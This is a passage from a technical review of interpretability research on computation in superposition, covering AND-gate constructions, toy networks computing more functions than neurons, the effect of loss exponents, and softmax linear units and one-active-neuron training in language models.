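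The constants differ much less at realistic sizes. For ten active features among a million, Li and colleagues' fuller formulas give widths of about 2,600 and 1,500 for the first requirement and 2,200 and 1,400 for the second. If the network has to handle every set of k active features, the width must grow as k² log m, as it does for recovering features with a weighted sum.

We can infer little about weight-sparse networks from these results, because they measure the width of the stored vector and give every AND its own unit, so no neurons are shared. They also assume a dense random dictionary, in which every feature writes to every dimension and every unit reads from every dimension. Li and colleagues show that 16 k log m is also enough for other fixed distributions of entries, including ones with a fixed share of zeros, but they leave open whether the thresholds for getting every output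 right also hold for those distributions.

### Choosing which ANDs to compute

The universal AND layer always computes the same set of functions, and the readout determines which ones the network uses. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* accounts for that choice in its lower bound. It shows that networks that can be set to compute any ordered list of N ANDs, with the inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition, need at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons.

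The bound comes from a counting argument. Each list defines a different function, so the network needs a different parameter setting for each list. Specifying a list takes on the order of N log N bits, and a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer has on the order of n² parameters, each with a fixed number of bits. Adler and Shavit prove that the bound still holds if the network is allowed to make errors on some inputs.

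They also give a construction that comes close, using on the order of √N log N neurons. For a million ANDs, this is about 20,000 neurons, compared with a lower bound of about 4,500, ignoring constants in both. The construction makes no errors as long as the number of active features stays bounded, and its outputs can feed into another network of the same kind.

The method depends on how many outputs each input affects. If no input affects more than N^(1/4) outputs, each AND has its own small set of neurons, called a channel, and these channels can overlap. Both inputs of an AND write to its channel, which then computes the result. An input that affects many outputs would write to too many channels and cause too much interference, so the network uses a shared code for those inputs.

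The layer of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict the lower bound, even though its width grows only as a power of log m. It computes every pairwise AND, so it does not have to select a list of them, and its neuron count leaves out the readout weights. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the layer has about 500,000 nonzero input weights, but reading out all the ANDs takes about 12.5 million.

The counting argument also limits weight-sparse networks. Each nonzero weight stores information in its position, up to about 2 log n bits, as well as in its value. Storing N log N bits therefore takes at least on the order of N nonzero weights. A weight-sparse network can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, but it cannot be set to compute an arbitrary list of ANDs much longer than its number of nonzero weights.

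### Packing small networks into a large one

When a computation spans several layers, errors in one layer become inputs to the next. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. According to their proof sketch, a network can then emulate a deep circuit of width m on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, using on the order of m^(2/3)k² neurons per layer, up to logarithmic factors.

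Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, pack whole networks instead of single ANDs. They correct an earlier version of the construction, in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. Suppose a large network with n neurons per layer must contain T small networks, or circuits, each w neurons wide, with at most k active on any input. The construction copies each small neuron onto S neurons of the large network and reads its value back as their average. Any two circuits share at most one of these large-network neurons. T can then grow as n²/(k²w²), up to logarithmic factors, so the number of circuits scales with the number of parameters in the large network rather than the number of neurons.

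For example, 10,000 neurons per layer can hold 1,000 separate circuits of width ten. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up with hand-coded weights, used S = 6, for which the overlap rule allows at most 33,300 circuits. If three are active at once, the typical error is on the order of √(kTw²/n²), which is about 0.32 for 33,300 circuits and 0.1 for 3,300. The practical gain over separate circuits may therefore be closer to threefold than thirtyfold.

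Most of the error comes from circuits that should be off. Active circuits leak a little signal into them through shared neurons, and the weights of the inactive circuits pass it back to the active ones in the next layer. Without suppression, this noise would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/n) per layer. The construction relies on the flat part of the ReLU to block the noise, so a neuron stays at zero unless one of its circuits is active.

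Linsefors and Bushnaq expect that in any network computing in superposition over several layers, each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise. They do not expect activations to be sparse in general. Two neurons can form ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so it can block noise even while both neurons are active. They note that about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in their construction. If they are right, sparse wiring is a better sign of this kind of computation than sparse activations, and a limit on weights would do little to prevent it.

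### Trained networks found a dense circuit

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND task and found a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. The standard setup had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The neurons fed into a trained linear readout with no limit on its weights. Training used weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights.

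The weights into each neuron took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern. For any pair A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights from A and B. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05 when no other feature is on.

| Active features | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
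|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features add noise, but it has no strong bias because the weights average close to zero. The readout reduces the noise by averaging over many neurons in each class.

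A readout can recover the ANDs from a layer with random, untrained weights for a similar reason. For Gaussian weights without biases, the readout of Hänni and colleagues adds the activations of neurons where A's and B's weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. If only A is on, both groups have the same average activation and cancel. If A and B are both on and the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average is about 0.80 for the same-sign group and 0.33 for the other, so a clear difference remains. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the loss rose by only a constant factor, so most of the learning in this task can happen in the readout.

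Newgas offers two reasons why training tends to produce the dense circuit. The first is accuracy. Each neuron in the dense circuit is noisier than in the sparse one, but the readout can average over many more neurons. Newgas estimates that the error variance scales as k²/n in the dense circuit and as k/(√n (log m)²) in the sparse one, so the dense circuit is more accurate when n is large and k is small.

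This comparison uses the value of p from the proof, which does not make the wiring sparse at the size of the experiment. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, it would connect each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs, even with natural logarithms. If we instead use p = 0.05, as in the earlier example, and keep the constants in the estimate, the variances are proportional to about 10k²/n for the dense circuit and 19k/n for the sparse one. They are about equal with two features on, and the sparse circuit has the lower variance with three. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the ReLU changes the variance by the same factor in both circuits, but it gives little reason to expect dense circuits to be more accurate in general.

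The other reason is weight decay. A readout that spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over 25 neurons has squared weights that sum to 0.04. With 10,000 neurons, the sum is 0.0001. Weight decay therefore favours using as many neurons as possible. This may explain why training did not give each AND its own neuron even when there were enough neurons, a result that Newgas reports in both the paper and an earlier post on the same experiments, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*.

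The experiment also lacked the noise that makes sparse wiring useful in deeper networks, because its inputs were exact and it had only one layer of neurons. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks learned dense connections with clean inputs but sparse ones when she added noise to imitate a later layer. She cautions that she used squared error, which may be the wrong loss for encouraging superposition. Still, her result suggests that the dense circuit is partly a product of Newgas's setup.

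### Training under a limit on weights

None of these experiments limited the number of nonzero weights, so they do not directly test whether training under such a limit would find the sparse construction. A strict limit would rule out Newgas's circuit, in which every neuron must connect to every input. The limit would also work against weight decay, which favors spreading each computation out.

Training should find the sparse construction fairly easily, because the subsets are random. A layer whose nonzero weights are in random positions already makes the ANDs readable, so training only has to find the readouts. Some small networks have learned related solutions without any limit on their weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained one that learned a sparse code, and Shi and colleagues cite networks that, when trained on chosen lists of ANDs, route inputs into channels for particular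 outputs. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly used the same mechanism as a hand-built one.

The sparse construction uses fewer neurons but more weights. In the example with 1,000 features, it needs about 13 million nonzero weights to compute and read out all 499,500 ANDs. Giving each AND its own neuron takes only two input weights and one output weight per AND, or about 1.5 million in total. If later layers use only some of the ANDs, separate neurons still need fewer weights, with three per AND instead of 25 plus a share of the input weights.

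A limit on nonzero weights therefore favours giving each AND its own neuron if the layer is wide enough. The sparse construction becomes attractive when neurons are also scarce. With only 10,000 neurons for 499,500 ANDs, the network has to share neurons among ANDs or leave out most of the ANDs.

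## Small trained networks with more functions than neurons

Researchers have trained several small networks to compute more functions than they have neurons, to see whether the networks use the same neurons for multiple functions or leave some functions out. Because the researchers chose the functions, they could examine how a network handled each one, which is much harder in a language model.

### Absolute values

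In an early experiment of this kind, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons can compute one input's absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three inputs and six neurons learned this solution, using one neuron for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side.

They then trained networks with 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values without sharing. Each input was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise fell between −1 and 1. Errors on each input counted 0.8 times as much as errors on the one before it. The result depended on how often each feature was present:

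| Each feature present | What the neurons did |
|---|---|
| 30% of the time or more | Each neuron served one feature |
| 10% | A few neurons served slightly more than one |
| 3% | A small number of neurons served many of the less important features |
| 1% | More neurons did so |
| 0.1% | Every neuron served many features |

Sharing neurons between features could reduce the loss only slightly, because the 80 least important features accounted for 1.2% of the total importance. A network that computed only the 20 most important features would have had a low loss. Sharing still appeared once features were rare enough, and it began with the unimportant features.

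At intermediate levels, many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones. In one recurring arrangement, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and writes to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's with a weight of 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second neuron corrects this error by responding to positive values of A and pushing B's output below zero, which a final ReLU then sets to zero.

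Elhage and colleagues inspected the weights by eye to judge how many features each neuron served. Weights alone do not show how accurately the network computes each absolute value.

They also trained networks to reproduce ten input features through five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, the best of 1,000 trained networks represented each feature with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the network appears to use every pair, one for each feature. But this network only had to store its inputs, and its ReLUs did no useful computation.

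### One hundred functions, 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network that seemed to compute twice as many functions as it had neurons. For each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix wrote the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. One layer of 50 ReLU neurons read from the stream and added its results back to it. The transpose of that matrix read out the 100 outputs. The residual connection already carried x, so the neurons apparently had to supply only ReLU(x).

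The naive solution gives each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignores the other 50 functions. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is present, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, and several neurons contributed to each function.

Braun and colleagues built the network to test a method for splitting a model's weights into components, and the method found a component for each of the 100 functions. They suspected that the solution depended less on feature sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead, but they could not settle the question. Newgas notes that the two are hard to tell apart in toy models whose hidden layer is narrower than the input.

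### What the residual connection contributed

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to its residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the readout of one input picks up about 3% of every other input that is present. The neurons must correct this as well as compute ReLU(x). The task is therefore equivalent to training a plain layer of neurons to output

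y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a mixing matrix that contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

The extra work makes the task easier. To see why, suppose two features, A and B, have only one neuron between them. If they share it, the neuron computes ReLU(a + b) and adds half of its activation to each output. When A is 1 and B is absent, the outputs are both ½ instead of 1 and 0, so the squared errors add up to ½. The same happens when only B is present. If the neuron is used only for A, the squared error is 0 when only A is present and 1 when only B is. That also averages ½, so sharing the neuron doesn't reduce the error.

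The same is true of the larger network without mixing, at least when one feature is present at a time. Each output is then proportional to the feature's value, as long as that value is positive, so a 100 × 100 matrix of slopes describes the outputs. The correct matrix is the identity. Because everything passes through 50 neurons, the actual matrix has a rank of at most 50, and its squared differences from the identity must add up to at least 50. The naive solution reaches this minimum, so no way of sharing neurons can do better on these inputs.

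Mixing breaks the tie between sharing the neuron and using it for one feature. Suppose the correct outputs are now 1 for the feature that is present and m for the other. If the features share the neuron, the best output weights are (1 + m)/2, and the squared errors add up to (1 − m)²/2. If the neuron responds only to A, the squared errors add up to (1 + m²)/2 on average over the two cases. Sharing lowers the error by m whenever m is positive, because the false output for the absent feature is now partly correct. With 100 features and random overlaps, sharing works for many groups of features.

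The experiments of Bhagat and colleagues fit this explanation. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, then rose as it grew further. To test whether mixing merely helps training find a solution that would work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

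The weights support the same conclusion. The neurons read from and write to directions that lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace that M amplifies. A hand-built network derived only from M also beat the naive loss, but it did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues caution that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars.

Bhagat and colleagues also explained the earlier puzzle about sparsity. The original study had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained at, which hid that there were two kinds of solution. Networks trained with features present at most about 5% of the time spread their neurons over all 100 features. Networks trained with features present at least about 20% of the time gave half the features a neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant.

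The original network did share neurons, and it responded to every feature at about 70% of the correct strength. But its low loss was poor evidence of computation in superposition, because the network could also lower its loss by reproducing the mixing.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the network had to output exactly ReLU(x). They kept the 100 inputs and 50 neurons, with no biases and with each feature present 2% of the time. Under the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. After Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the original study, suggested changing the loss, they trained the network on the average fourth power of the error, called L⁴ loss, and it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

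One measure of how evenly a network spreads its errors is the standard deviation of the errors on the 100 functions divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the others have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five exponents above 2 that were tested, from 2.5 to 8. The results barely changed across ten runs with different random starting weights.

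The network had learned a sparse code. Each feature had large positive weights (about 0.34) to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights (about −0.02) to the others. Each neuron served 10 to 12 features. About 11% of the input weights were large, although training did not require sparse weights. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

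An intervention supports this account. The researchers placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The second feature then had the largest output for every such pair. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, while small differences in how strongly each neuron fires do not.

They then tried to describe the network with three numbers: one weight for all connections inside the code, one for all connections outside it, and a scale for the output weights. With the trained network's own code, this simplified version had 1.13 times the original loss. The three numbers do not include the code itself, which specifies whether each of the 5,000 connections is large or small, so the researchers also tested codes they had designed, with five neurons per feature.

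| Network | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Designed code, balanced, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Trained network's own code, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random code with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Balanced code without reducing overlaps | 1.67 |
| Random code without reducing overlaps | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant for the rest | about 26 |
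| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

In a balanced code, every neuron is used for the same number of features. Only the best designed code had a loss close to the trained network's, at about 1.1 to 1.2 times as high, so it matters that features overlap as little and as evenly as possible. But even the worst code did far better than any network that ignored half the functions. This is good evidence that the code explains most of the performance, and that training did not depend on finding one special code.

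The remaining gap comes from details of the individual weights. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, and this pattern explains about two thirds of the variation within the code. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were again spread fairly evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same kind of code. As Shi and colleagues point out, this study and the two before it share a senior author, Stefan Heimersheim, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

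### Why the exponent matters

The example with two features and one neuron also shows why the choice of loss affects whether features share a neuron. Let the loss be the error raised to the power q. If the features share the neuron, both outputs are wrong by ½, for a total loss of 2 × (½)^q. If the neuron is used for only one of them, the average loss is ½ for every q. The two losses are equal at q = 2, and sharing gives the lower loss for any larger q. At q = 4, sharing reduces the loss from ½ to ⅛. This matches the experiment, in which every exponent above 2 led to sharing.

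A loss with a higher exponent favours many small errors over a few large ones, and sharing neurons produces many small errors. By squared error, the L⁴ network is worse than the naive solution. When a feature is present, the network outputs about 0.81 times the correct value, because larger outputs would also increase the false readings for absent features. If a matrix of slopes has rank at most 50 and its diagonal entries average 0.81, its squared differences from the identity must sum to at least 69, compared with 50 for the naive solution. The network's squared error is therefore at least 38% higher on inputs with one positive feature.

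Nearly all of this error consists of false outputs for the 99 absent features, which are typically at least 0.08 in size when the active feature is 1. The comparison of errors across functions omits these outputs because it covers, for each function, only inputs on which the corresponding feature is positive. The L⁴ loss includes them but gives them little weight, since 0.08 to the fourth power is only about 0.00004.

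Whether small false outputs matter depends on how later layers use them. A later neuron with a negative bias could remove most of them, while a layer that sums many outputs could let them accumulate. The absolute-value network had a final ReLU and bias, which may be why it learned to share neurons under squared error when the compressed-computation network did not. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on more than the exponent of the loss.

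### Recognising names

A network can also use few neurons to handle many cases without computing a separate function for each case. *Computation in Superposition* describes a network that receives a first and last name and must decide whether the pair names one of eight famous athletes. The network could solve this task with one neuron per athlete, each computing the AND of that athlete's first and last names.

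The post's first hand-built network uses six neurons instead. Each neuron has a list of four athletes and fires if it receives both a first name and a last name from that list. Each athlete is on exactly three lists, and the output is "famous" if at least three neurons fire. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, but "Peyton Ruth" activates only two because it combines the names of two athletes who share only two lists. The number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of athletes, and 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

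A trained network with six neurons only partly used this method. A couple of its neurons added to the output for famous pairs, as predicted. Others worked in pairs to subtract from the output when the names did not match. The network gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. If Peyton scores 2 and Manning −2, their total is zero. If Ruth scores −1, the total for "Peyton Ruth" is 1. One neuron in the pair computes ReLU(s), where s is the total, and the other computes ReLU(−s), so one of them fires whenever the names do not match.

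Two such neurons can recognise any number of pairs, as long as each name has a unique score and appears in only one pair. A hand-built network does this, and a trained network with two neurons could also learn the method. The two neurons compute only the size of the mismatch between the names, so the ratio of memorised pairs to neurons overstates how much computation is in superposition. Both neurons are zero for every famous athlete, so a later layer could not use them to tell Peyton Manning from Babe Ruth. In the six-neuron code, by contrast, the three active neurons identify the athlete.

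The subtractive method works because the task requires only a single yes-or-no answer. A language model that recognises a name usually has to recall other facts about the person, so it has to keep track of which person was named. This favours the shared code or separate neurons, although the model could still use subtraction for some checks. The post reports that the six-neuron network uses a mixture of methods but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

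### Codes in networks trained on logical formulas

A network can share neurons between functions even when it has enough to give each function its own. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to compute an OR of eight ANDs, which is true when both inputs are on in at least one of eight pairs. Eight neurons would have been enough for the ANDs, but the trained network spread each AND over several neurons. For example, inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights to the same six neurons, and one of those neurons also served three other ANDs.

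These overlaps produced false signals when inputs from different pairs were on. Other neurons, with negative output weights, countered the false signals by responding when only one input of a pair was on. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than arrangements with separate neurons. If they are right, some neuron sharing in larger networks may be an accident of training that saves no neurons.

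Most individual neurons were not readable, but the network's structure was regular enough to recover the formula from its weights. Matching each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar absolute values identified nearly all the pairs correctly when the network had enough training data.

The researchers also tested whether training could fit more functions than neurons. They trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with up to 64 ANDs, each taking four of 32 inputs. At all three sizes, errors began to appear once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. The researchers acknowledge that these networks did not really achieve superposition.

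Their explanation is that the codes run out of space. A neuron helps to detect an AND if it has positive weights from all four of its inputs and a positive weight to the output. About half the input weights are negative, which helps the network distinguish four inputs from the same AND from four inputs that belong to different ones. About half the neurons vote against the answer being true. With j neurons, ℓ inputs and k ANDs, each AND can then have about

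jℓ/(16k)

neurons that detect it. The networks began to make mistakes when this number fell below about two.

This limit depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. Two neurons per AND are available if k is at most jℓ/32, which equals the number of neurons only because there were 32 inputs. With 128 inputs, the same formula would allow four times as many ANDs as neurons. The researchers kept the number of inputs fixed, so they did not test this. They report that networks could handle many more ANDs when each AND had only two inputs, because the ANDs' codes can overlap more. The failure at one AND per neuron may therefore be specific to this setup.

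### What a limit on width forces

A network with more functions than neurons cannot give every function its own neuron, so it must either drop some functions or have them share neurons. Dropping functions was better under squared error with a linear output, while sharing was better under L⁴ loss. Subtraction avoided the choice by replacing many functions with one. Language models train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct next token, so these results do not show which option to expect in them.

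Adding neurons would not necessarily stop functions from sharing them. The network trained on eight ANDs had twice as many neurons as it needed, but they were still polysemantic. A model wide enough to give every function its own neuron may need some further pressure to do so.

A limit on nonzero weights could provide that pressure only if it is strict. Even without such a limit, only about 11 of the 100 weights into each neuron of the L⁴ network were large. If the network can do without the small negative weights, allowing each neuron a dozen nonzero input weights would barely change the network's code.

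## Softmax linear units and the one-active-neuron limit

Limiting activations is another way to discourage features from sharing neurons. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained language models with an activation function that makes neurons compete. By 2023, they had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Many neurons in both kinds of model still had several meanings, but for different reasons.

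### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of totals computed by the layer's neurons. The function multiplies each total xᵢ by exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), which is that neuron's share of the layer's summed exponentials. The shares add up to 1, so a neuron keeps most of its total only if that total is well above every other neuron's. GeLU, a common activation function in transformers, instead multiplies xᵢ by a number that depends only on xᵢ.

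In a layer of four neurons, a feature that puts all its strength on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 95% of its length. A feature of the same length spread over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (½, ½, ½, ½) and keeps only 25%. This favors aligning features with single neurons during training. The activation function also weakens features that have their own neurons but appear together, since (4, 4, 0, 0) becomes about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0).

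The researchers tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand by comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, an evaluator who didn't know which model it came from spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. The evaluator counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

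In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

### Small activations that normalisation restores

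SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models performed like ordinary models of between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. All the interpretability figures come from models with the extra step.

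The researchers had added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later concluded that it probably also let features that were spread over several neurons survive. LayerNorm divides the activations by their standard deviation, so a weak pattern of activations gives the same output as a scaled-up version of that pattern.

Suppose feature A uses only the first of four neurons and feature B is spread over the last two. The table leaves out the learned scaling that usually follows LayerNorm.

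| Present | Totals | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| A and B | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

After SoLU, B's activations are about a tenth of A's, so someone looking for strong activations would probably overlook them. After LayerNorm, the patterns for A and B have the same length. When both features are present, B almost disappears. Its two neurons exceed the unused second neuron by only 0.03, compared with 2 when B is alone. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and other features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

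LayerNorm also cancels the part of SoLU that makes neurons compete. The sum of exponentials is the same for every neuron in the layer, so dividing by it only rescales the whole vector, and

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The model would produce the same outputs if each neuron applied x · exp(x) separately. That function still amplifies large totals more than small ones, and LayerNorm adds some competition, as the last row of the table shows. But the suppression visible in the SoLU activations depends partly on where they are measured. The evaluators judged neurons by their activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the activations after it.

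To check whether features were hidden this way, the researchers compared the passages that activated neurons before and after LayerNorm. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, though the researchers had the same impression of many others.

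"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the models improved once they could use spread-out features again. This evidence is fairly weak, since the extra LayerNorm may have helped for the reasons it was originally added. SoLU also accounted for only part of the gain in interpretability. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

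### What the strongest examples leave out

The evaluators saw only passages on which a neuron fired strongly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to make strong activations easy to interpret. The 60% figure therefore shows that many SoLU neurons have a clear main feature, but these neurons may also have weaker ones, as many neurons in the absolute-value network do.

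*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that changing the activation function also raised the scores of neuron explanations written by GPT-4. However, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the scoring method mixed the examples that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones. For a neuron that rarely fires, the score mostly measures whether an explanation distinguishes strong activations from zero.

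Bricken and colleagues instead sampled activations evenly from weak to strong. In an ordinary one-layer model with 512 neurons, their annotator gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. This result can't be compared directly with the 35% that passed in the earlier study, because the models and criteria differ too much, but it shows how much an interpretability rating can depend on the examples chosen.

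The same paper gives a less favourable verdict on SoLU, that it may make some neurons more interpretable while making others even less so.

### Training with one active neuron

SoLU leaves small activations nonzero, so LayerNorm could restore features hidden in them. A stricter method would set small activations to zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding a loss penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. This raised the loss on the task itself, because the networks in effect dropped the least important features. They expected that something similar could be done for language models, though the models would probably perform much worse, and thought that even a poor model without superposition would be valuable for research.

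Bricken and colleagues then tried several ways of making activations sparse during training. In the most extreme version, only one neuron was active at a time ("1-hot" activations). They report that this eliminated superposition but that individual neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that the approach could not produce fully monosemantic language models, no matter how much performance one gave up.

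The paper says very little about the experiments behind this conclusion, omitting the size of the models, their loss and the share of neurons that remained polysemantic. Its list of contributions credits Brian Chen with running the experiments and describes models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation", which is slightly weaker than a strict limit of one active neuron. The paper relies mainly on a theoretical argument, which Chen developed after seeing these results.

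### Why one neuron covers several contexts

The cross-entropy loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D. Only one occurs at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it makes one prediction for each state.

If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, the model has to divide its probability equally among the other three tokens. The loss is 0 in context A and ln 3 (about 1.10) in each of the others, for an average of 0.82.

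If the neuron fires in both A and B, two tokens remain possible in every context. The model gives each a probability of ½, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Compared with a neuron that fires only in A, the loss is 0.69 higher in context A but 0.41 lower in each of the other three, so the polysemantic neuron has a lower average loss.

Squared error does not give the same result. If the model's error is the sum of squared differences between its four probabilities and the correct answer, the two arrangements tie:

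| The neuron fires in | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The gap under cross-entropy can be much larger with more contexts. Suppose 1,000 equally common contexts share a layer of 100 neurons, with exactly one neuron on at a time. If each neuron covers ten contexts, the cross-entropy loss is ln 10, or 2.30. If 99 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the remaining 901, the loss is 6.13, not much better than the 6.91 of a model with no neurons. The squared error is 0.9 for both arrangements.

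Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can even favour monosemantic neurons when some features matter more than others. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains why by modelling a layer as having a fixed capacity to divide among features. In this model, features share neurons only if giving any one of them slightly more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount.

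If monosemantic and polysemantic solutions have equal loss, a small change to the training method might be enough to select the monosemantic one. Adam Jermyn and colleagues once hoped to exploit this. They trained MLP layers on a compressed-sensing task and found strongly monosemantic and strongly polysemantic solutions with the same loss. According to Bricken and colleagues, later work on more realistic tasks suggested that this tie was specific to the compressed-sensing task.

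The cross-entropy argument can fail when one context is much more common than the others. If context A occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33, and a neuron for A and B gives 0.44. An on-off neuron is most useful when it divides the cases fairly evenly. This exception probably matters little for language, where most individual features are rare and a neuron for only one of them would almost always be off.

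Width matters more, because with 1,000 neurons for the 1,000 contexts, each context could have its own neuron and the loss could fall to zero, so the model would gain nothing by combining contexts. However, a limit of one active neuron makes it hard to give each context its own neuron in practice, because features of language occur in combinations. To represent ten languages and 100 topics with one active neuron, a layer needs a neuron for each of the 1,000 combinations. With two active neurons, it needs only 110, one for each language and one for each topic. The one-active limit may therefore create some of the pressure towards polysemantic neurons, and a model with a few active neurons could do better.

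### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If only one on-off neuron in a layer can be active at a time, the layer can't hold features in superposition, because each neuron can stand for at most one distinguishable feature. A neuron that fires when either A or B is present is still polysemantic, but the layer then represents only "A or B", and no decoder could distinguish the two from the layer's activations.

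*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls polysemanticity a local property, which we can establish by studying one neuron, and superposition a global one. The distinction affects what to do about a confusing neuron. A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active learned features, could separate features in superposition, but it could not tell A from B if the layer's activations were the same for both.

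The model as a whole may still distinguish context A from context B even if the MLP layer's neurons do not, because the residual stream carries information around the layer. The residual stream could also hold many such features in superposition, and a limit on the neurons would not prevent that.

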